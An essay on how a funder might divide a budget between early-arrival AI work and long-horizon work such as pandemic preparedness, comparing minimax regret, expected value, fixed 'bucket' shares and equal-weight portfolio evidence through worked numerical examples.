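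After a year, 90% of the first group have completed a year of high school, so the programme's average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. The district recalculates and offers the programme to 40% of the next group. As further results come in, the share rises to 50%, then 70%. After four years the district knows that the average is 3.1, and every student gets the programme. Manski calls this adaptive diversification.

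Part of the appeal of dividing the students is that the division is itself an experiment. A funder who makes grants for pandemic preparedness may learn whether the grants work, but will learn nothing from them about when AI will arrive. That evidence has to come from other sources, and it may never settle the question as four years of school records do.

Whether minimax regret keeps dividing the budget depends on the kind of evidence. Manski considers a planner who has results from a random sample of people who received a new treatment. He shows that if welfare rises in proportion to the average outcome, minimax regret gives the treatment to everyone when enough of the sample do well and to nobody when too few do, and divides people only in borderline cases. This holds even for small samples, and he suggests it might count against the rule as easily as against splitting. But a large enough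 sample of that kind would show which choice is better. Forecasts of AI are more like the studies from other countries, where no amount of the available kind of data is sure to show this, so minimax regret can still divide the budget.

A funder can still recalculate every year. If news about AI raised its probability range for early arrival from 0.15–0.6 to 0.3–0.8, the funder would move 34 units from long-horizon work to early-arrival work under minimax regret. If the bottom of the range then rose above one third, the funder would also move the 7 units left in long-horizon work.

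## Whether reasons for dividing money between moral views apply to dates

None of the decision rules gives a funder a reason to stop recalculating its shares, but philanthropists who divide their budgets into buckets mostly defend the practice on other grounds. They argue that some views about how to do good cannot be compared on a common scale, so no calculation could divide the money properly between them. This argument is strongest for moral disagreements and weaker for the arrival date of transformative AI, which is a question of fact.

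### Chickens, humans and the choice of unit

Holden Karnofsky described the problem in a 2018 update on how Open Philanthropy planned to allocate its money. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to two moral views. On one, improving a chicken's life is worth 1% as much as improving a human's, and on the other it is worth nothing. A chicken then counts for 0.5% of a human on average, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens beats one that helps 1,000 humans, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens does not.

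This calculation measures everything in human lives, but the funder could use chicken lives instead. On the animal-friendly view, a human is worth 100 chickens. On the other view, a human is worth an astronomical number of them, say a billion to keep the arithmetic finite. The average is about 500 million, so helping one human now beats helping 300,000 chickens, which reverses the advice without any change in the views or the credences.

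The answers conflict because averaging a ratio and averaging its inverse give inconsistent results. If the funder holds the value of a human constant, the view that chickens matter dominates the average, but if it holds the value of a chicken constant, the view that they don't matter dominates. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. If two moral views have no common unit, they are incommensurable, and a funder can't work out which has the higher expected value.

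One could defend the human unit on the grounds that people know suffering from their own experience and can only judge a chicken's by comparison. That defense may work for suffering, but it helps less when the views disagree about whether suffering is what matters.

### A common unit for dates

Two people who disagree only about when AI will arrive could accept every payoff in the 100-unit example and assign different values to p, the probability of early arrival.

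It helps to imagine that the table's two columns stood for two moral theories. Nothing would then fix the size of a unit in one column relative to the other, so the funder could multiply everything in the late column by any positive number k. Early-arrival work would be worth 4p + k(1 − p) and long-horizon work 3k(1 − p), which puts the tipping point at

p = k / (2 + k).

The tipping point is about 0.05 when k = 0.1 and about 0.83 when k = 10, so a funder with no way to choose k could justify almost any decision. But the columns stand for arrival dates, and both count the same thing, such as lives saved. A life saved is worth the same whether AI comes early or late, so k is 1 and the tipping point is one third.

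A careless funder could still make the mistake from the chicken example by averaging ratios. Long-horizon work does three times as much good as early-arrival work if AI comes late and none if it comes early. If p is the probability that AI comes early, the average ratio is 3(1 − p), which favours long-horizon work until p reaches two thirds. The inverse ratios are one third and infinity, and their average favours early-arrival work for any p above zero. Both answers are wrong, as the funder can see by going back to lives saved. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* attributes much the same distinction to the writer Brian Tomasik, who thinks that the ordinary version of this puzzle can be solved but the version with rival moral theories cannot, because each theory's numbers make sense only within that theory.

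Events will also provide some evidence about who was right. If one person gave early arrival a probability of 0.6 and another gave it 0.3, an early arrival would be modest evidence for the first person's view, because that person considered it twice as likely. This evidence would come too late to help with the budget, but no event would provide even this much evidence about how much a chicken matters morally.

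Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, doubt that the result will be so clear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that people may not know whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists even after someone has built it, partly because the concept is so imprecise. But the funder can ask whether the pandemic programme had time to reduce the risk of pandemics before AI transformed it. That should be easier to judge than whether a system is AGI.

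### How the funders treat questions of fact

In his update, Karnofsky asked how far to model worldviews as "agents" with different goals, and how far to model them as empirical beliefs that the funder can give probabilities and handle with expected value. Agents with different goals might deserve separate budgets, but expected value clearly suits a disagreement between two people who have the same goals and different AI timelines.

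Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that the ordinary expected-value approach would be appropriate for someone who ignores chickens because they think chickens aren't conscious, since that doubt is about a fact. Yet the evidence on animal consciousness was very thin. The funder's own report on the subject gave probabilities that various species were conscious, and simple ignorance was one of the main inputs. So in Karnofsky's scheme, a badly supported probability was not enough to give a view its own bucket.

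The simplest bucket scheme would split the money equally between the animal-inclusive and human-centric views. Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled", though he thought it relieved many of the problems with using one scale. He preferred to adjust the shares for how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and how good its opportunities were. He expected at least half the money to go to the worldview concerned with the long-term future.

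That worldview would have covered both uses of money in the 100-unit example. Karnofsky listed pandemic preparedness and risks from advanced AI as candidates for the same group of buckets, where the funder would judge grants by how much they improved civilisation's long-term prospects. Under his scheme, AI work and pandemic work could therefore compete within one moral view.

The plan did include one strictly fixed share, with 5% of the funder's giving each year going to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that does not depend on exotic or speculative claims. The reasons were partly about character and signalling, as Karnofsky thought a funder shows its values by making a real sacrifice for them every year. A funder who gave to pandemic preparedness every year for this reason might be behaving admirably, but it wouldn't be insuring itself against a wrong AI forecast.

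The funder, the leading practitioner of worldview diversification, let a probability of AI arrival influence where its money went. Karnofsky judged in 2016 that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. According to *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 interview by 80,000 Hours, this judgement was an important part of the case for giving AI risk special attention. Cotra, who worked on these questions for the funder, studied AI timelines when it later planned to expand its giving, because they seemed to her basically the most urgent of the empirical questions that could change the budget.

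Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, still rests its main case for dividing its money on moral uncertainty. It argues that evidence can't settle disagreements about whose welfare counts, because "values aren't empirical facts", and that its uncertainty is far deeper than an investor's uncertainty about which asset will do best. Someone deciding whether to prepare for early or late AI arrival is much more like the investor, because their uncertainty, however extreme, is about what will happen.

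However, the organisation also describes its uncertainty as "empirical, moral, and methodological". None of its four worldviews is defined by a date for AI, but methodological uncertainty could support a better argument for dividing money between dates, because people with the same values can disagree about what counts as a good reason to believe a forecast.

### When the doubt is about the method

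Some people ignore animals because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight based on so little knowledge, and would rather keep conventional views. An expected-value calculation would account for this distrust by giving it a probability and using that in another estimate of the same type. Karnofsky considered this question-begging. Someone who doubts that a method works shouldn't be reassured when the same method is used to assess that doubt.

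The same thing can happen with AI dates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack any sound basis, because forecasters have neither records of similar events nor a precise model to calculate from. Suppose the funder respects this position and includes it in an average of models, with a weight of 0.3 and a p of 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly complain that the funder has treated their objection to the forecasts as another forecast.

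This is the best argument for extending the defence of buckets from moral views to dates. Its strength depends on how much of the doubt is about method.

A good part of the disagreement is about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because companies, laws and habits take time to adapt, however fast the technology improves. When the forecasters behind *AI 2027* asked them to describe the world in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They refuse to describe 2035 or 2045 in the same way because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. But evidence can bear on the claim about slow adoption, and the other side uses evidence to dispute it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points to doctors who type treatment plans into a language model to check for mistakes, mostly without waiting for their institutions to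 adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also joined efforts to agree on indicators that could help decide between the two worldviews.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) objects to using probabilities of human extinction from AI to justify public policy, especially policy that restricts people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens reasons they can accept. It does not object to private decision-makers using such forecasts, and a philanthropist is a private decision-maker. The paper also describes its objection as empirical and says that better evidence could in theory change the situation.

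Narayanan and Kapoor were more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, as measured by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought that passing exams meant little. They wrote that if they had believed the same number about real parity with humans, they would have supported making a safe transition to such AI a global priority. So they were willing in principle to let a date influence what people work on.

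*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a sensible defence of forecasting progress but a weaker defence of forecasting extinction, because nobody will ever have a track record of predicting it.

The 2025 essay goes further and rejects cost-benefit analysis based on such probabilities for making AI policy, but it does not recommend fixed shares. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work for policy, because a measure that protects against one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. They prefer "no regret" policies that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. However,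 they call compromise healthy in funding research on risks, which is the part of their essay most favourable to buckets. This may be because funding one research question rarely makes another harder to answer, but an integrated rule could also fund both.

### Distrust does not point to a late date

A funder who takes the objection seriously could widen its range of probabilities instead of averaging. If it extended the original range of 0.15 to 0.6 down to 0.05, minimax regret would lower the early-arrival share from 59 units to 48. People who expect slow change would then influence the budget without anyone having to decide how likely they are to be right.

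The funder might go further and conclude that no limits on p are justified. Minimax regret would then give 67 units to early-arrival work, more than it got under the original range. So with these payoffs, a funder who completely distrusts the forecasts gives less to the work favoured by people who expect late arrival. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways. For dates it clearly does, because someone who rejects all the models has no more reason to expect AI in 2060 than in 2030. To favour a late date, they need a further belief, such as that the world usually changes slowly, which is also a forecast, though a simpler one.

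A thorough sceptic could reject the range and the payoffs along with the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the direction of the effects is uncertain for many AI policies. The defenders of buckets are right that we can't use an integrated rule to answer someone who doubts all its inputs. Using it to overrule them would beg the question, just as using expected value did.

Funders who divide a budget into fixed shares still have to choose the size of each share. One approach in Karnofsky's update is to give each worldview a share in proportion to the probability that the funder would endorse it after a very long process of reflection. For a moral view, that may be the best anyone can do. For a date, the probability that a perfectly informed funder would believe in early arrival is just the probability of early arrival, p, so the funder still needs p to set the share.

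Choosing the share by feel doesn't avoid the problem of unreliable probabilities. With square-root returns, a funder who gives 60 units to early-arrival work makes the same grants as one who maximises expected value with p at about 0.40, even if the first funder never wrote down 0.40 and has good reasons to distrust it.

A bucket defined by its standard of evidence would be easier to defend. Like the money for straightforward charity, it would fund only grants whose case doesn't rest on speculative modelling. This would give people who distrust such modelling a share of the budget without claiming to measure their distrust. But the bucket would not separate grants by whether they depend on AI arriving late. Hospital preparations for ordinary epidemics might qualify, while a programme to prevent an engineered pandemic from ending civilisation probably would not, even though both might depend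 on late arrival. The rest of the budget would still have to be divided between early-arrival and long-horizon work.

### A disagreement about pandemic spending

Disagreements about values and dates are often mixed. Cotra described worldviews as a mash-up of philosophical commitments, rules of thumb and empirical views. She also pointed out that people with common-sense values already care about reducing pandemic risk, as one goal among many, without giving enormous weight to future generations.

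Suppose two advisers, Ana and Ben, disagree about a pandemic programme that needs eight years to produce results. Ana would rather fund AI safety, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives first. Ben puts the chance at 20% and wants to fund the programme. It sounds like a disagreement about dates. They agree on what a unit of money would do:

| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
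|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | Cuts the chance of extinction by 4 in a billion | Cuts it by 1 in a billion |
| Pandemic programme | Nothing | Cuts it by 3 in a billion and saves 40 lives in smaller pandemics |

With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 8 of them on average. Ben counts only those 8. Ana also counts future generations and values the same cut at 800 lives. (Karnofsky suggested that someone wary of speculation about the far future might cap its value at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today, so Ana is at the top of that range.)

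Let w be the value, in lives, of cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion. AI safety work is then worth w(1 + 3p), and the pandemic programme is worth (1 − p)(40 + 3w). The funder can separate the two disagreements by calculating the result for every combination of their views.

| | Ana's date (p = 0.5) | Ben's date (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's values (w = 800) | AI safety 2,000, pandemics 1,220 | AI safety 1,280, pandemics 1,952 |
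| Ben's values (w = 8) | AI safety 20, pandemics 32 | AI safety 12.8, pandemics 51.2 |

AI safety is the better choice only given both Ana's date and her values. If Ben accepted only one of these, he would still choose the pandemic programme. They could therefore argue about timelines alone for years without agreeing on the grant.

The tipping point is about 0.34 with Ana's values and 0.64 with Ben's. Most of that gap comes from whether future generations count at all. Even with w at 80, a tenth of Ana's figure, the tipping point is 0.38, so Ana and Ben don't need to agree on how many people might live in the future.

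The moral part of the disagreement has the same problem as the chicken example, because the result depends on the unit. If the funder gives each adviser's values a credence of one half and measures everything in lives, the average w is 404 and the tipping point is 0.34. If it measures everything in reductions of extinction risk, a life is worth either 1/8 or 1/800 of a unit, so the average gives a w of about 16 and a tipping point of 0.53. A funder who accepted Ana's date would choose AI safety with one unit and pandemics with the other. Averaging the two dates avoids this problem because it gives 0.35 in either unit.

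The funder could therefore give Ana's values and Ben's values 50 units each and use the same probabilities of early arrival in both buckets. If the funder applied minimax regret with a range of 0.15 to 0.6, all of Ben's units would go to pandemics and 29 of Ana's would go to AI safety. If the range then rose to 0.3 to 0.8, 16 of Ben's units and 46 of Ana's would go to AI safety. Total spending on AI safety would rise from 29 units to 62, while the moral split would stay at half and half.

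## Whether fixed shares protect against a wrong model, and what they cost

Defenders of fixed shares offer them as insurance against a wrong forecast. The premium is the loss from using them when the forecast is right, and the payout is the gain when it is wrong. Both are easy to work out for the 100-unit budget.

Suppose the funder's forecasters put p, the probability of early arrival, at 0.6, when a proper reading of the evidence would give 0.15. With constant returns, the funder does 145 units of good instead of the attainable 255, a loss of 43%. An even split would have done 200 units, a loss of 22%, so it would have protected the funder from losing the other 55 units.

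If the 0.6 estimate is right, the funder could have had 280 units, but the even split still yields only 200. That is 80 units less, or 29% of the attainable value.

Compared with trusting the 0.6, the even split loses more if 0.6 is right than it gains if 0.15 is right, so it does better on average only if the chance that 0.15 is right exceeds 59%. But a funder with that much doubt has an average p below one third, and would do better still by putting everything into long-horizon work. With constant returns, then, the even split never does better on average than putting everything into whichever kind of work the average p favors. A funder might still choose it to limit the worst loss, as people do when they insure a house. In these two cases the even split loses at most 29%, whereas trusting 0.15 when 0.6 is right loses 57%.

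The even split also protects against only some forecasting errors. It does better than following the forecast only when the forecast and the right p are on opposite sides of the tipping point. If the forecast is 0.6 and the right p is 0.4, the forecast is badly wrong, but early-arrival work is still the better choice, producing 220 units compared with 200 for the even split.

### Protection from diminishing returns

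The table shows how much of the attainable value the funder loses in each case, with constant returns and with square-root returns.

| What the funder does | Constant returns, 0.15 is right | Constant returns, 0.6 is right | Square-root returns, 0.15 is right | Square-root returns, 0.6 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 0.6 | 43% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Acts on 0.15 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 20% |
| Acts on the average, 0.375 | 43% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
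| Splits half and half | 22% | 29% | 4% | 7% |

With square-root returns, a funder who is wrong about p loses only 20%, because it already spends some money on both kinds of work. Averaging the two estimates halves the error in p. Since the loss grows roughly with the square of that error, it falls to about a quarter, from 20% to 5%. The even split does slightly better than averaging in one case and slightly worse in the other.

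If returns diminish this steeply, a funder can get most of the protection without fixed shares, as long as it assigns some probability to the other estimate and maximises expected value as usual.

With constant returns, averaging gives no such protection, because all the money still goes to early-arrival work at an average of 0.375. This strengthens the case for fixed shares over the single broad distribution. But the 59/41 split from minimax regret loses at most 26% in these two cases, slightly less than the even split's 29%.

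The fixed split does much worse when the payoffs change. Suppose the funder can support the outstanding pandemic project, which does 8 units of good per unit of money if AI comes late. That project is the better use of the money at both values of p, so the funder does not need to hedge between them. Splitting the budget evenly still loses 39% of the attainable value if p is 0.15 and 6% if p is 0.6.

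### Equal weights in the stock market

The invented payoffs can't show how often real estimates are so bad that a simple split does better than an allocation based on them. Investors have a similar problem, even though they have far more data.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models for choosing an optimal portfolio with the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among N assets. The researchers used seven datasets of monthly returns, including those of S&P 500 sectors, American industries and national stock markets. Each month, a model estimated its inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months and chose a portfolio, which the researchers scored on the next month's return. None of the models consistently beat 1/N.

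*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, compares portfolios of S&P sectors by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. With perfect hindsight, the standard optimal portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. When it was estimated from past data, its ratio fell to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal shares (1/N).

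The optimizer's curse is extreme here. In the draft's example, two assets move almost exactly together and both have a true expected return of 8%. If an investor estimates one of the returns at 9%, the model puts 635% of the money into that asset and −535% into the other, which is sold short. The split of the 100-unit budget is similarly sensitive to small errors near its tipping point. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard model would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50.

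These results are good evidence that ignoring an estimate can be better than optimising on it. But some of the conditions that favour 1/N are missing from the funder's problem. The funder has only two uses for its money, and optimisation does better when there are few assets, because there is less to estimate and an equal split diversifies less well. The funder also can't put a negative amount into pandemic preparedness, and in the study the models that allowed short selling did much worse than those that banned it. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N only as a benchmark and aren't recommending it as a strategy.

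### Equal weights as a worst-case choice

Pflug and colleagues prove that equal division is rational under high ambiguity and show why. Their investor has a best guess about the distribution of returns but considers every distribution within a distance κ of it, and chooses the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk. That risk equals the risk under the best guess plus a penalty, which is κ times a constant times a measure of how concentrated the portfolio is. Equal weights minimize this penalty, and as κ grows, the penalty outweighs all the investor's beliefs about particular assets.

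They tested this on seven market indices, using 151 weekly returns from 2007 to 2010. With one common measure of risk, the best portfolio was divided exactly equally once κ reached 0.026, about a third of the level at which their theorem guarantees an equal split, so equal division may not require extreme doubt. But like DeMiguel and colleagues, they don't recommend it in general. They treat its success as a sign that the model of returns isn't accurate enough, and advise the investor to improve the model or choose a more robust objective.

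Unlike κ, which can grow without limit, the funder's doubt about p is bounded, because p must lie between 0 and 1. A unit of early-arrival work therefore does between 1 and 4 units of good, and a unit of long-horizon work between 0 and 3. These payoffs still affect the split when p could be anything, so minimax regret then gives two thirds of the money to early-arrival work rather than half.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves that an equal split (1/N) is exactly right for an investor whose beliefs treat all the assets as interchangeable. A funder who knew only that there were two uses for the money would hold such beliefs, but this funder also knows that their payoffs differ.

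### Replies from defenders of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor results of optimised portfolios to expected returns estimated from a short run of recent data, which are often implausible. When they used longer samples, or even simple assumptions that were merely plausible, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising.

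Another reply concerns how DeMiguel and colleagues compared the standard model with 1/N. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), Kirby and Ostdiek showed in 2012 that the model beats 1/N on most of the same datasets if it aims for the same expected return as 1/N.

However, the original finding has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023 and again found that no model consistently beat 1/N. But the number of statistically significant wins over 1/N rose from 5 to 19 on the Sharpe ratio, and from 2 to 12 on a measure of risk-adjusted return. They think this is probably because markets have become more volatile.

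The most useful reply for a funder is a compromise. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, blend an optimised portfolio with an equal one. (The Talmud advises dividing one's wealth into thirds.) If δ is the weight on the optimised portfolio, the best blend has

δ = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂),

where π₁ is the loss from the equal split's being the wrong portfolio and π₂ is the loss from noise in the optimised one. When the two losses are the same size, δ is one half and the blend loses only half as much as either portfolio would alone. In a simulation with 25 assets and 120 months of data, 1/N had a risk-adjusted return of 3.85%. One of the more careful optimising rules had −7.85% by itself and 5.79% after blending.

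Tu and Zhou use the equal split as a starting point, whereas a bucket scheme commits the investor to keeping it. Their investor would hold something near 1/N when the estimates were poor and move money away from it as the evidence improved.

### Averaging forecasts equally

Equal weights also have a good record in combining forecasts, a task closer to the funder's. A plain average of several forecasts often beats an average with carefully estimated weights, a long-standing puzzle that Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*. They show that equal weights are best when each forecast's errors overlap to the same degree with the errors of the whole group. When they forecast American stock returns from 13 economic and financial indicators, the best weights were close to equal for forecasts one month ahead, but optimised weights did better for forecasts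 one or two years ahead.

This evidence supports the broad distribution more than it supports buckets. Giving each of the funder's three models a weight of one third yields p = 0.35, almost the same as the funder's earlier 0.345. Nobody has a set of scored arrival forecasts from which to estimate better weights, so a plain average is a sensible default. With square-root returns and p = 0.35, the funder would put about 52 of the 100 units into early-arrival work, an almost even split that it never had to choose in advance.

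### One arrival and no track record

The stock-market results are hard to apply here because transformative AI will arrive at most once. An investor who chooses badly sees the losses in the monthly returns and can change method. Over several hundred months, good and bad luck also tend to even out, so the researchers can tell which rule is better. The funder gets at most one arrival date and can't rerun history to see how a different split would have done.

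If 120 months of returns are too few to estimate a portfolio, a funder with no past arrivals to learn from should trust its estimates even less. That is a reasonable argument for caution about p, and arguably for equal shares, but the funder can't work out how far to move towards 1/N. Tu and Zhou can do so because they can estimate from data how noisy their portfolios are. The funder has no such data for p, so the right blend could be almost all equal split or hardly any. The stock-market studies show that a simple split can beat a noisy estimate, but not whether it does so for AI dates.

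### Improvements that separate buckets miss

Even if dividing the budget is a good idea, not moving money between the shares has a drawback. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder who gives each cause a set sum every year. Good opportunities don't arrive at a steady rate, so the weakest grant a cause can afford will be better in some years than in others. The funder can then end up with a worse result for every cause than a different allocation would have given.

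In the following example, each grant costs 10 units of money, and each bucket measures the good it does in its own way.

| | Early-arrival bucket | Long-horizon bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Best grant it can't afford would do 30 | Weakest grant it funds does 10 |
| Year 2 | Weakest grant it funds does 10 | Best grant it can't afford would do 30 |

Suppose the long-horizon bucket lends the early-arrival bucket 10 units of money in the first year and gets them back in the second. Each bucket gains 30 units of value in the year it has the extra money and gives up 10 in the other year, so both end up 20 ahead. Over the two years, each still spends the amount the funder promised it.

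Finding this improvement doesn't require comparing the kinds of good the two buckets do, so the argument applies even to a funder who thinks such comparisons are impossible.

Sempere accepts that letting buckets trade could fix the flaw, but he considers it a hack because the exchange rate between causes would depend on who negotiated best. He suspects the funder would do better to work out how much it values each kind of outcome. He admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which would include most of what this funder supports. The problem is smaller for AI dates, since the results of both buckets can be measured in lives saved.

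Each bucket could also save money or borrow against its own future budget. In the example, the early-arrival bucket could spend 10 units of its second-year money in the first year, and the long-horizon bucket could save 10, which gives the same result without a trade. Saving for a better year works less well for the early-arrival bucket, because AI may arrive first.

Loans between buckets could weaken the protection that fixed shares give against a wrong model. Suppose the people running the early-arrival bucket become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the pandemic bucket, promising to repay when things calm down. If their forecasts are wrong in the way the funder feared, pandemic work will have lost money because of the error. A limit on total borrowing would help, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

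Sempere quotes a more flexible answer from Coefficient Giving. If one worldview offers an outlier opportunity to do a huge amount of good, and pursuing it would take only a modest and common amount from another worldview, the funder should pursue it. Under this principle, the funder would probably move money to the outstanding pandemic project. Sempere finds the principle inelegant. It also requires someone to judge what is huge and what is modest across buckets, which strictly fixed shares rule out.

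A simpler way to make the buckets more flexible is to let people who put p at 0.6 control the early-arrival bucket, without requiring them to fund only early-arrival work. They would choose the pandemic project themselves, because it is the better use of the money even at p = 0.6.

### Who lists the views?

Equal shares depend on how the funder lists the views, just as they depend on how it lists the causes. Suppose the funder starts with two views, that AI will arrive before 2035 and that it will arrive later, and then splits the second into arrival before 2050 and arrival after. The total share for arrival after 2035 rises from a half to two thirds.

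The table gives the losses with constant returns.

| Views on the list | Share for early arrival | Loss if 0.15 is right | Loss if 0.6 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035; later | 1/2 | 22% | 29% |
| Before 2035; 2035 to 2050; after 2050 | 1/3 | 14% | 38% |
| Before 2030; 2030 to 2034; later | 2/3 | 29% | 19% |

People seem to be influenced by the list of options, at least in experiments. Pflug and colleagues describe a study by Benartzi and Thaler in which people divided imaginary pension savings among funds. Those offered more stock funds put more of their money into stocks. Huberman and Jiang later looked at real American pension plans and found that about two thirds of investors spread their money evenly, but they found no statistical evidence that the list of funds distorted investors' choices. A foundation's staff may be as sensible as those savers, but they also choose which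 options go on the list.

Setting shares in proportion to credence avoids the problem. If the funder gives late arrival a credence of 0.4 and divides it into two views with credences of 0.25 and 0.15, their shares still add up to 40% of the budget. But the funder then still needs credences in arrival dates.

### Errors that every bucket shares

Splitting the budget between arrival dates protects against being wrong about the date, but not against a mistake that affects both shares. For example, if both kinds of work help only when governments act on the results, and governments ignore them, the payoff is zero however the money is divided.

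A missing option is just as serious. Suppose both views leave out a third kind of work that does 4 units of good per unit of money whenever AI arrives. Spending the whole budget on it would do 400 units of good, while the even split does 200. Even if the funder knew that p was exactly 0.6, the best use of the two existing buckets would do only 280. The money spent arguing about dates would have been better spent looking for other things to fund.

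Pflug and Pohl found that doubt can even be a reason to put the money in one place. Their investor knows how each asset behaves by itself but not how the assets move together. As that doubt grows, the best portfolio becomes more concentrated, whereas it becomes less concentrated when everything about the returns is in doubt. In the worst case all the assets fall together, so spreading the money no longer reduces the risk, and the investor may as well hold the best one. A funder who fears that its AI and pandemic grants could fail for the same reason is in a similar position.

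### Lobbying, staff and lost skills

The best reasons for a preset share may be practical. A rule of half and half takes one sentence to explain, costs nothing to compute and lets grantees plan. It is also hard to manipulate. Under expected value with constant returns, anyone who can argue p up from 0.33 to 0.34 captures the whole budget, and the people with the most to gain are often the ones who know the most about AI. A preset share removes that prize. (They may instead argue about which views belong on the list, or relabel their grants, but they have to do it in the open.)

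Constant adjustment is expensive too. For the S&P sectors, Gelmini and Uberti found that 1/N required monthly trades worth about 2% of the portfolio, compared with 288% for the standard optimal portfolio. Stocks can be sold quickly, but a pandemic laboratory that loses its funding also loses its staff, and they may not come back when the forecast changes.

Suppose the funder's estimate of p alternates between 0.37 and 0.30 from year to year. Moving the whole budget each time does 211 units of good in one year and 210 in the next, compared with 200 a year for the even split. The even split does more good if each move wastes more than about 5% of the year's money, and closing one programme and starting another could easily waste that much.

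An integrated rule can account for the cost of moving money if the funder includes it in the payoffs. The rule would then move the budget only when the expected gain exceeded that cost. Few funders could estimate the cost well, so a preset share may be a decent approximation.

### A minimum share

A funder who mainly wants to protect skills can set a minimum for each kind of work and let an integrated rule allocate the rest. Suppose it has a budget of 100 units a year, constant returns and a p of 0.6. Keeping 15 units in pandemic work reduces the good it does by 24 units a year. If it closed the programme and then learned that the right p was 0.15, it might need two years to rebuild, losing 110 units of good in each. The minimum is therefore worth keeping if the chance of such a reversal in the coming year is above about 11%. A fall in p from 0.6 to 0.15 would be a drastic change of mind,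 even after the revisions of 2026. But if 5 units were enough to keep the core staff together, a chance of about 4% would justify the minimum.

In their draft, DeMiguel and colleagues tested a similar strategy, which minimised risk but had to give every asset at least half of an equal share. On the Sharpe ratio, it ranked above every other strategy that an investor could have followed without hindsight, including equal shares (1/N). It beat 1/N on four of the six datasets they reported, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. In Gelmini and Uberti's update with the same 120-month window, it again beat 1/N on four of six datasets, and two of those four differences were significant.

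For a funder with two kinds of work, a minimum of half an equal share is 25 units for each. With constant returns, the funder loses 14% of the attainable value by keeping this minimum if its estimate of 0.6 is right, but the minimum cuts the loss from 43% to 32% if 0.15 is right. With square-root returns, the funder loses less than 1% in the first case, and the minimum cuts the loss from 20% to 14% in the second. When the outstanding pandemic project appears, the funder can give it 75 units, compared with 50 under a half-and-half rule.

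A minimum share protects against losing people or skills as well as a fixed share does, because those survive as long as the programme does. It protects less against lobbying, since half of the budget would still depend on p. A funder who worries about lobbying could also limit how much money moves in any one year. A full fixed share makes most sense for a funder who doesn't trust its own staff to estimate p honestly and who expects few opportunities good enough to justify breaking the rule.
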